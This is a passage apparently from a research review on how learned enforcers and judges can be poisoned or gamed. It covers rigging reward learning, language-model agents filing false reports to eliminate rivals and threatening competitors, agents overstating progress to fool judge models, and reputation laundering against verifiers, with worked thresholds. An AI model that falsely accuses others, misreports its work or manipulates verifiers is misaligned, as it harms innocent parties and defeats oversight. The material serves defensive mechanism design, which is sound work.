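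People could plan to corrupt the labels, without needing a reinforcement learner to stumble on the idea. In their driving example, Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a shared database of sanctions, such as honks and one-star reviews, that every car can read and write. Hypothetically, a company that wanted cars to treat a competitor's cautious driving as a violation could have its own fleet honk whenever the competitor's cars drove cautiously.

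### When the classifier kept learning

The closest experimental evidence comes from a version of the CNM whose classifier never stopped learning. Vinitsky and colleagues ran it ten times in Clean Up with Startup Problem, and the agents' collective return rose sharply at first and then quickly decayed.

The researchers could not establish the cause and offer two tentative explanations. One is that agents stop free-riding faster than they stop shooting. Exploration still produces some random shots, and most of these hit cooperators because few free-riders are left. The classifier then learns to recommend punishing cooperators.

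The other explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it had learned about something because its training data no longer includes it. After the group suppresses free-riding, the classifier trains on few examples of free-riders, loses the ability to classify them and stops supporting sanctions against them. Free-riding can then return.

The stray-shot explanation amounts to accidental label poisoning. The appendix's loss makes it more plausible, because the classifier's threshold falls along with the overall sanction rate. Suppose that violations have almost disappeared and only 0.5% of opportunities end in a sanction. If cleaners are hit on 0.6% of opportunities, perhaps because they stand still, the classifier's best output for them is about 0.55. Agents would then earn α for hitting cleaners, so they would hit them more often.

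But forgetting would lower the collective return too, and the published curve, which covers one game, shows only that return. Stray shots and forgetting could also happen together. A researcher could separate their effects by saving pictures of known cooperators and free-riders, then scoring them with the classifier at intervals during training. Rising scores for cooperators would support the stray-shot explanation, and falling scores for free-riders would support forgetting.

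Vinitsky and colleagues responded by freezing the classifier after a fixed number of steps, setting its learning rate to zero. Freezing blocks all later poisoning, accidental or deliberate. It also makes permanent whatever the classifier has learned by then, including any mistakes from the early period when agents fire mostly at random or to get food.

The researchers used the classifier's accuracy to guide their timing. In Clean Up they tried 50 million and 100 million steps and settled on 50 million, and in Allelopathic Harvest they tried only 100 million. High accuracy doesn't protect against poisoning, because a classifier that has learned to flag agents beside ripe berries would score well as long as agents kept shooting agents there.

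Freezing also conflicts with part of the design's purpose. The paper presents decentralised agents as suited to lifelong learning without a separate training phase, and suggests that cars could use a record of sanctions to adapt to driving customs in different cities. A frozen classifier cannot adapt to a new city, and if the designer lets it resume learning there, local agents can poison it again.

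In another of the Clean Up variants, each classifier trains only on sanctions that its own agent witnessed. This would limit the number of classifiers that a false label reaches. But if an agent spent most of its time near a persistent enforcer, that enforcer's shots would make up more than 1 in 16 of the sanctions in its record, so its classifier would be easier to poison.

Correcting a false label may not undo all of its effects, so a designer can't assume that a correction will restore agents' earlier behaviour. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 96% of agents copied a forbidden cheat that a shared record labelled as accepted. When the researcher added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it. This is indirect evidence, because the agents were language models reading a record, not classifiers training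 on one, and the false label permitted a forbidden act instead of forbidding a harmless one. The cheat also gave the agents working code to copy, which a sanction does not.

### Rewards that an agent can rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed agents that learn their reward function while already acting to maximise it. Their theory helps explain why freezing works against poisoning and what else would work.

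In the paper's running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker earns 10 points under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child effectively chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so loses it a point under either reward function, because the 9 points left are more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

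Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy cannot change, on average, which reward function it learns. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) the average reward function that the process assigns after that history. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise it is riggable. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to accept a result that is certain to be worse under all of them, as the child does when it pays to ask its mother.

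An *uninfluenceable* process satisfies a stricter condition. The correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, written μ, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

If both parents always agree, asking either one merely reveals a fact that was already settled, so the child cannot influence the answer.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess player who is assigned a colour by coin toss and rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the player can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of a reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The player still benefits from the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By analogy, a designer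 who monitored only how many agents a classifier flags would miss a change that swapped planters for an equal number of free-riders.

The researchers tested these ideas on a grid of twelve squares, with money for a banker on one side of the agent and a stethoscope for a doctor on the other. Each step cost 0.1 points. The agents learned by trial and error, over 1,000 runs for each setting. The standard agent adopted whatever the first parent it asked had told it, while a "counterfactual" agent treated the mother's answer as correct whether or not it had asked her. The table gives the value of the best policies, judged by the mother's answer:

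| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent did | Standard agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently, either answer equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both always agree | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

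When both parents would have said "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking them. Without an answer, it stayed evenly split between the two careers, so it valued the money at 5, half of 10, which was more than the 1 point for the stethoscope.

Before the freeze, the CNM is riggable in this sense. A policy of zapping agents beside ripe berries produces different records from a policy of leaving them alone, and therefore a different reward function for later sanctions. After the freeze, agents cannot change the reward function, but they can still fool it with an engineered observation because freezing it does not correct its errors.

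The agent in the rigging experiments had an advantage that a CNM enforcer lacks. Its reward function could change mid-episode, and it observed its current belief about its goal, so it could quickly learn the consequences of visiting a parent through trial and error. The experiments show that a learner can discover rigging when the effects are immediate, but they don't show whether a CNM agent could discover it over millions of steps.

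The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer specifies a fixed default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an instruction to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

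The nearest equivalent for a norm classifier might be to train it on sanctions from a separate population in which nobody earns α or loses β. The enforcers that later use the classifier could not poison it. But the agents in the separate population would still zap one another for food, so their labels could be misleading even if nobody rigged them.

Poisoning exploits the same feedback that helps CNM groups coordinate. A classifier trained elsewhere would therefore resist poisoning, but it could not amplify a beneficial norm that emerged in the group using it. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar limit, noting that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

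### Filters that learn to block the innocent

The computer security paper *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno et al., 2006) distinguishes causative attacks, which alter what a system learns, from exploratory attacks, which target a system that has already learned. It also separates attacks on integrity, which let harmful inputs through, from attacks on availability, which make the system reject legitimate ones. Poisoning a norm classifier so that it flags harmless acts is a causative attack on availability, while showing a trained classifier an engineered observation is an exploratory attack.

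*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes a causative attack. Some defences against computer worms look for suspicious network traffic and automatically write a signature, a pattern used to block it. In an allergy attack, the attacker sends suspicious traffic containing patterns found in ordinary requests. The defence writes a signature for those patterns and then blocks legitimate users. As in the CNM, the attacker never touches the filter and only supplies the examples it learns from. But this attacker wants to disrupt a service, whereas an enforcer would profit from each wrongful verdict.

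### Songs with false owners

YouTube faced a fraud in which the profit did come from the verdicts. Its *How Content ID works* explains that the system compares uploaded videos with audio and visual files that copyright owners submit. When it finds a match, it makes a claim against the video. Depending on the owner's settings, the claim can block the video or run ads on it that earn the owner money.

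Jose Teran admitted that he and Webster Batista had falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 song titles, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). They received about $23.4 million, an average of less than $470 per title. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men* (2021), citing the indictment, reports that the scheme ran from 2017 until at least April 2021. A judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison.

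The official release does not name Content ID. TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* connects the case to it, and reports that the pair's company was never a direct member of the programme but worked through a trusted third-party company that had access. Hundreds of artists later came forward, and the court ordered the two men to pay $3.3 million in restitution, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*.

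The videos may well have contained the songs they were matched to. The false information was in the ownership record, so testing the matching software would not have revealed the fraud. YouTube acknowledged in its first transparency report, in 2021, that reference files with flawed ownership data can cause problems. One false record was enough to redirect the payments for a song, whereas poisoning a CNM classifier requires outweighing other people's labels. The fraud also took money from the real owners instead of punishing a target for a violation.

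YouTube restricts access to Content ID partly to prevent abuse. In the second half of 2023, YouTube judged that over 6% of the videos named in removal requests on its public web form involved a likely false ownership claim. The rate of attempted abuse on the web form was ten times the rate on the tools with limited access. The CNM has no such restriction, since any agent that can fire can add a label.

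YouTube's Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. They therefore successfully disputed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

The system's false positive rate could be lower or higher than 0.35%. The claimant is the first to review a dispute and has 30 days to respond before the claim expires, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. In its report for late 2023, YouTube counts a dispute as resolved in the uploader's favour when the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond in time, so some of these claims may have been valid. Many false claims may also have gone undisputed, because an uploader who knows they used somebody else's song has little reason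 to check whether the claimant owns it.

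## False reports by language-model agents

An agent can get a rival punished by accusing it of something it never did. Ye and Steinhardt studied false accusations among language-model agents that competed for reward and could report one another for breaking written norms. A report could permanently remove the accused from the competition.

The enforcers in earlier sections trained on the rewards they earned, but these agents' networks stayed fixed. They could adapt only by reading their own observations and actions from the last five rounds. The experiment therefore shows how existing models use a reporting system when they stand to gain from abusing it, but it does not test what they would learn from millions of steps of training on reward.

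### Three competitions

The agents competed in three simulated environments:

- **Social media:** 16, 32 or 64 agents each write a post advertising a product. Sixty-four simulated users each vote for one post or abstain, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
- **Chatbots:** Agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns one point.
- **Fishery:** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish. Each may catch up to 100 per round and earns a point per fish. The remaining fish reproduce, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 are left. Twenty agents that each tried to catch 100 would empty the lake in the second round.

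The norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising rules. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds. An agent could report any number of rivals in a round, once each, and was told in its instructions that a report might get the target banned. Every round it saw a list of banned agents, but not who had reported them.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning the model Qwen3-Next on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples involved reporting or these environments, but earlier research found that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents came from the same model, fine-tuned on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone cannot explain the differences between them.

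Other bad agents were created by prompting. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs and ignore ethical constraints, without mentioning enforcement. Another also hinted that they could use the reporting system to remove rivals, and the most explicit told them to do so.

### What the agents reported

In the first experiments, any report removed its target. The fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly false reports in the social media and chatbot environments, where reports removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports.

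Ye and Steinhardt attribute this difference to the agents' incentives. A social media agent competes with every other advertiser for votes, so it gains from removing any of them, honest or not. In the fishery, agents that overfish threaten everyone's income, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real violators.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that competition motivated the false reports. One agent decided to report a rival because the rival's post about a speaker might take away the agent's own customers. Fine-tuned bad agents wrote such reasoning far more often than good ones. A few also sent messages threatening competitors or asking other agents to report a third party.

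The rewards fit the strategic interpretation less well, because the bad agents filed false reports in the chatbot environment, where they gained little, and mostly refrained in the fishing environment, where false reports would have benefited them. Reports carry no penalty in these runs, and every fisher an agent removes leaves more fish for the rest, so a selfish agent would gain from reporting moderate fishers too. In the chatbot environment, removing an opponent of average strength does not increase an agent's expected number of wins, because the agent will meet another opponent instead. The agent may still rise on the leaderboard, since the removed rival stops winning.

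Fishery agents can see everyone's catch, whereas social media agents see only the most popular posts. This may make real violators easier to identify in the fishery, but the false report rate hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of visible posts from 4 to 16. The share of agents who are violators also cannot explain why reports were mostly false in the chatbot environment and mostly accurate in the fishery, if the researchers' samples of transcripts are representative. In those samples, their judge flagged 55% of fishery agents, 31% of social media agents and 56% of chatbot agents, so a random accusation would be right about as often in the chatbot environment as in the fishery.

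The chatbot agents also received a reminder that the other agents did not get. In pilot runs they seldom reported anyone, so the researchers told them to think about how to improve their leaderboard standing and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Good and bad agents got the same reminder, so it cannot account for the difference between them. But it mentioned winning and reporting in one instruction, and bad agents might have connected the two less often without it.

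Some of the reports counted as false were probably true. When the more expensive judge checked a sample of the agents that the cheaper judge had cleared, it found violations by 13% of them in the social media environment, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in the fishery. The samples were drawn from all cleared agents, whether or not they had been reported, so the rates among reported agents could differ.

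In the social media and chatbot environments, agents with bad prompts that told them only to win filed modestly more false reports than good agents. They approached the fine-tuned agents' level only when the prompt also hinted at abusing the reporting system. In the fishery, even agents told only to win filed false reports far more often than fine-tuned agents did, and reports eliminated most of the population within three rounds.

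### A second model and more competitors

The main pattern held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the fine-tuning with GPT-OSS-120B. The bad agents again filed mostly false reports in the social media and chatbot environments and mostly accurate ones in the fishery.

In the social media environment, neither good nor bad agents reported anybody after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, perhaps because they had trained too little to use the report command. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, bad agents filed more false reports and good agents filed more accurate ones.

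The number of competitors had no clear effect on bad agents' false report rate, which stayed roughly flat even though an agent gains less from removing a rival when there are more of them. If 16 social media agents share 64 votes equally, each gets 4, and removing a rival raises that to about 4.27, a gain of 0.27. With 64 agents, each gets 1 vote, and removing a rival adds only 0.016, about 17 times less.

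Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be worthwhile at any level of competition, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to it. Both explanations are plausible when reports are free, because even a tiny gain then justifies a false report. Charging a fee per report could help distinguish them, since an agent that weighed the fee against the gain would stop filing false reports in large populations before small ones.

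### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five enforcement mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Checked** asks a small language model to verify each report and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** works like Checked but also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports, and verifies an accusation only when the accusers' reputations add up to a threshold.
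- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote but penalises each further false report more heavily than the last.

One model verifies reports during the competition, and a separate judge decides afterwards who was guilty, so the researchers could count how many compliant agents each mechanism removed. The verifier, Qwen3-0.6B, is small enough to check many reports with little compute. It reads the norms, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason.

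The judge, GPT-5-mini, also reads the agents' private reasoning, which neither the verifier nor the reporter can see, so it could label an agent a violator for something the agent only planned. The judge gives each agent a single label for the whole simulation, so an agent that broke a norm in round 2 counts as correctly removed even if an invented report got it removed in round 10.

To score a mechanism, the researchers tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents it had removed after each round. They plotted one against the other, measured the area under the curve and divided it by the area that random removal would give over the same range. A score of 1 is no better than random. A mechanism that removed violators at three times the rate of compliant agents throughout would score 3. The score does not depend directly on how many agents a mechanism removes. A mechanism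 that removed 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents could score the same as one that removed 6% and 2%.

The table gives these scores, called *normalised AUC*, with the best in each row in bold:

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
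| Social media | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
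| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery | Hinted to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Checking reports with a very small model improved on Naive in 11 of the 12 settings and tied in the other. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 settings and used less verifier computation than Checked in 8 of the 12. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to a designer who does not know what kind of bad agents to expect.

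Small differences between scores mean little. Against fine-tuned social media agents, EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the table, which used eight seeds, but 3.40 in a separate test with the same settings and four seeds. RepVote's 7.65 in the fishery, the highest score of all, may also be partly due to chance.

### Why Backfire does so well and so badly

Backfire had the best score in five of the six settings where the prompt mentioned abusing reports, but it also had the lowest score in the table, 0.72, against fine-tuned chatbot agents. A score below 1 means that a mechanism does worse than removing agents at random.

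Backfire does well when bad agents file many false reports, because each rejected report removes the agent that filed it. It has fewer chances to remove agents that break norms but seldom file false reports.

Backfire also removes good agents, because they file some mistaken reports and the verifier sometimes rejects true ones. If the verifier wrongly rejects 30% of true reports, a good agent that files one true report per round has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten rounds. An agent that never reports anyone runs no such risk, so adaptive agents may learn to ignore violations under Backfire.

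When an agent makes a false report, EscRepVote reduces the influence of that agent's later reports. It removes a bad agent only when other agents successfully report it. Removal can therefore take longer, but honest agents aren't removed for mistaken reports.

### How the reputation formula works

Both reputation mechanisms calculate an agent's reputation as

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + P)

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld and P is the penalty for those it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. After f rejections, P is f in RepVote. In EscRepVote it is

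P = k(1 + 2 + … + f)

with k = 3 in the main experiments. The first rejection adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

| Rejected reports | Reputation in RepVote | Upheld reports needed to return to 2/3 | Reputation in EscRepVote | Upheld reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 4 | 1/6 | 18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 6 | 2/21 | 36 |

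When an agent reports a target, the mechanism adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. The verifier checks the target once this score reaches 2/3, and the score then resets. A new agent can trigger a check alone, while an agent with a reputation of 1/3 needs another accuser.

Under the published rule, however, the agent could also help itself by reporting the same target twice, because suspicion accumulates across rounds and would reach 2/3. It would need four reports after a second rejection and seven after a third, so the mechanism slows down a persistent false accuser but does not stop it.

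### Laundering a reputation

An agent can *launder* its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. In RepVote, if an agent files one true report for every two false ones, its reputation settles at 1/3 however many it files. If less than a third of its reports are false, it can keep its reputation above 2/3 indefinitely.

Tripling the fixed penalty for each false report lowers this limit to one seventh. Under EscRepVote, an agent's reputation eventually falls towards zero if any fixed share of its reports is false, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit for true ones grows only in proportion to their number.

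An agent can still file some false reports under EscRepVote if they make up a shrinking share of the total. Suppose it files 300 reports and wants to keep its reputation at 2/3 or higher throughout. It does best by building up its reputation with true reports first. It can then file up to 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 with the fixed triple penalty and 9 under EscRepVote. With only 15 reports, the limits are 5, 2 and 1, so the mechanisms differ much less in a short competition.

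These limits come from a proof about one agent with a fixed strategy. Ye and Steinhardt point out that the proof does not cover verifier errors or agents that adapt to their current reputation or coordinate with others. They say that a robust mechanism must resist this simple kind of laundering, but that resisting it is not enough to make a mechanism robust.

Verifier errors could undermine EscRepVote. Its formula counts the verifier's verdicts, so an honest agent whose true reports are sometimes rejected looks the same as a launderer. If the verifier rejected every tenth report from such an agent, the agent's reputation would fall below its starting value after the thirtieth report and approach zero as the agent kept reporting. A mechanism meant to run for thousands of rounds would gradually stop giving weight to reports from its most active honest agents.

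An agent that fools the verifier benefits twice, because the mechanism removes the innocent target and counts the false report in the agent's favour. One success would raise a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 3/4. The reputation system therefore gives little protection against an accuser that knows which innocent conduct the verifier mistakes for a violation.

The effect of k is less clear. The researchers tried values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in nine settings. A value of 3 was best in six of them and 1 was never best, but the results did not rise or fall steadily with k. For chatbot agents told to win, the scores were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 as k increased. The researchers attribute this variation to chance differences between seeds.

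### What a bounty would change

The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's environments gained only from removing competitors, and they could remove each one only once. A CNM enforcer, by contrast, earns α even if its target isn't a competitor, and it can earn α from the same target again after the target thaws.

Ye and Steinhardt suggest small bonuses for accurate reports as future work, because many violations go unreported when reporting is voluntary. They warn that each way of getting more reports would create its own attack surface. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues designed an incentive to monitor for violations in communities like Wikipedia, where members can legitimately disagree about what breaks a norm. They drew partly on peer prediction, which rewards a report based on how it compares with other people's reports instead of with a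 known truth.

Adding a bounty to Checked could change the incentives. If an accuser earned b for each report that the verifier upheld, and the verifier upheld a false report with probability q, the accuser would expect to earn bq from each false report and would risk nothing. Reporting every agent in every round would then be profitable however small q was.

Under Backfire, the accuser risks its own future income. Suppose that 16 social media agents each earn 4 votes a round and ten rounds remain. An accuser would lose 40 votes if the verifier rejected its report. If the verifier accepted it, the accuser would gain about 2.7 votes over those rounds from the removal of a rival. A false report is worthwhile only if q, the chance that the verifier accepts it, exceeds about 94%. A bounty of 10 votes would lower that threshold to 76%. In the last round the accuser has no future income to lose,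 so with a bounty any chance of success would be enough.

### How easily an accuser's words sway a model

An accuser might raise q through the wording of its reason, because the verifier reads that reason even though it is instructed to focus only on the target's actions and the norms. Ye and Steinhardt did not model an adversary that attacks the verifier directly. Two of their prompts encouraged agents to make their reports look reasonable, so the verifier probably read some misleading reasons. The results do not show how many reports succeeded because of their wording.

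Evidence from other tasks suggests that the wording of an agent's report can strongly affect how the agent is judged. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes a test that used 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' accounts of their reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. When the new accounts claimed progress that had not happened, two of the models judging the tasks passed 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed ones. Changing only the style, for instance to sound more confident, typically added 5 to 10 points.

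Warning the judges not to trust the agents' accounts helped only partly. For GPT-4o, the increase was 18 points with the warning and 27 without it. Judges with similar accuracy on the original records differed in how much the rewritten accounts affected their judgments.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, found smaller effects when 14 models graded incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Persuasive remarks irrelevant to the mathematics raised the average score by up to 8%. An increase of that size would change a verdict only in cases already close to the threshold, but an accuser can choose its target and might pick agents whose conduct is borderline.

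It is unclear whether a larger verifier would be safer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) cites earlier research that found that larger models and models trained to reason are harder to persuade, but Hwang and colleagues found that size gave little protection. Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than any open model they tested, so neither result gives much reason to trust it to resist a skilled accuser.

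In both experiments on wording, the text defended the work under review. An accuser instead attacks somebody else, and a verifier might respond differently to an accusation than to a defense. The verifier could also detect a false accusation if it carefully checked the target's actions.

### Letting the accused reply

Ye and Steinhardt's verifier reads the reporter's reason but no reply from the target. Suttle and Lillis, who study models as judges of difficult legal cases, argue that a judge has to be open to argument without simply following the more skilful advocate. By that standard, a designer would not want to hide the reporter's reason from the verifier, because the reporter may know something useful, such as which claim in an advertisement is false and why.

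Hearing the other side helps people judge which claim is true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. After reading a debate between two AI models, 57.6% chose correctly, up from 41.3% beforehand. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after), even though participants could question the model.

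The results for model judges conflict. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in tasks that combine images and text, judges were consistently more accurate when two expert models argued than when one advised them. Carro and colleagues found that debate brought weaker models no comparable gain in most settings. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

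They also let groups of judges deliberate. In groups of similar models, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. A designer who let the accused reply would therefore have to test whether this helped the verifier in use, and deliberation among copies of one model might lead them to the wrong verdict.

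## Independent and held-out detectors

A designer can reward an enforcer only when a second detector also flags the target. An *independent detector* differs from the first in its data, inputs or design, which makes the two less likely to err on the same cases. A designer can also use a *held-out detector*, which doesn't affect any agent's reward and is used only to measure how often rewarded sanctions hit innocent targets. The same detector can't serve both purposes, because agents rewarded based on its output have a reason to exploit its errors.

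### Requiring two detectors to agree

Suppose that manipulation makes detector A flag 40% of innocent targets, as in the earlier example, and that detector B wrongly flags 2%. If B's errors are independent of A's, both detectors flag 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8% of the manipulated targets. If half of the cases that fool A also fool B, both flag 20%. With one point per paid sanction and a cost of 0.1 points per attempt, the enforcer's prospects are:

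| | A alone | A and B, independent errors | A and B, half of A's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated innocent targets flagged | 40% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Net gain per attempt | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

Manipulation is no longer profitable when B shares fewer than about 26% of A's errors, so the detectors need not be perfectly independent. However, testing them on everyday scenes cannot show whether they are independent enough in the scenes that enforcers arrange.

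Requiring A and B to agree also removes many ordinary mistakes. When violations made up 0.5% of conduct, only 18% of the targets that A flagged were guilty. If B is as accurate as A and its errors are independent of A's, 91% of the targets that both flag are guilty.

Requiring both detectors to agree lets more violators escape. If each detector catches 90% of violations and their misses are independent, they will both flag only 81%. The figure would be 90% if they miss the same violations and 80% if they never miss the same one.

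The 0.8% figure also assumes that the enforcer learned to fool only A. Once the enforcer is rewarded only when B agrees with A, training favours scenes that fool both. If the two detectors' errors are independent, about one everyday innocent scene in 2,500 fools both by coincidence. Such scenes are harder to find than those that fool A, but an enforcer that found a reliable way to produce them could use it repeatedly.

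Hiding B's verdict until after the shot would slow this search. The designer could also deduct points when B disagrees. If the enforcer gained one point when B agreed and lost two when B disagreed, it would come out ahead on average only if B agreed with more than two thirds of its shots. A manipulator that fooled B half the time would lose an average of 0.5 points per shot. But when 5% of conduct violates the norm, B agrees with only 64% of A's flags, so an honest enforcer that fired at every flag from A would also lose slightly on average.

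### What makes errors independent

If both detectors use the enforcer's own picture, the enforcer can mislead both with the same arrangement. A fixed overhead camera would give B a picture that does not change when the enforcer circles the target, but it would not protect against framing. A detector that used the target's last hundred actions could identify the planting that a single picture does not show.

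Separate sensors do not help when the detectors were trained on the same misleading labels. All CNM agents train on one public record, so a poisoned label affects every copy of the classifier. Requiring several neighbours' classifiers to agree could add viewpoints, but not an independent standard for what counts as a violation.

Detectors can also share a badly written rule. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their stronger verifier, judges that followed the written criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the criteria preferred the original model's. The criteria rewarded completeness but left out other ways an answer could be bad, so better judges that applied them missed the same flaws.

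Retraining the same network from a new random seed changes less than one might expect. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks on general text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, again with different seeds. In each case, the 25 reward models scored about equally well on ordinary test data.

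The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and scored that answer with the others. Models built from the same pretrained network as the first tended to overrate the answer too, while models built from other pretrained networks scored it significantly lower. Models that differed only in the last stage of training therefore shared many errors.

A detector built on a different kind of network may still be fooled. Adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool one network, often fool separately trained networks too, a property called transferability. The Go program that Tseng and colleagues rebuilt around a vision transformer remained vulnerable to ring attacks.

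Research on language models suggests that independent detectors may become harder to obtain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Its preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not make those mistakes diverse enough.

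Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of causes was nearly identical. For instance, both often credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. Two verifiers can make the same kinds of error on different answers, so the similar mix doesn't show how often one answer would have fooled both.

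### What a panel of detectors adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

A panel of four judges is worth four independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if their errors are identical. The four-judge panels that Afrin and Shihab tested were worth about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8 independent ones. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses the same relationship between correlation and effective panel size to show that accuracy stops improving as a correlated panel grows.

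Averaging still helps with errors that judges do not share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on a proxy reward does better on the true reward when the two rewards are closer on the untrained model's answers. The paper also derives how quickly averaging separately trained reward models brings this benefit.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the benefit by having reward models choose among candidate summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ones the summarization model produced without selection. It preferred the chosen summary in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model chose, 87.3% when five models with different fine-tuning seeds chose, and 90% when the five also came from different pretrained networks.

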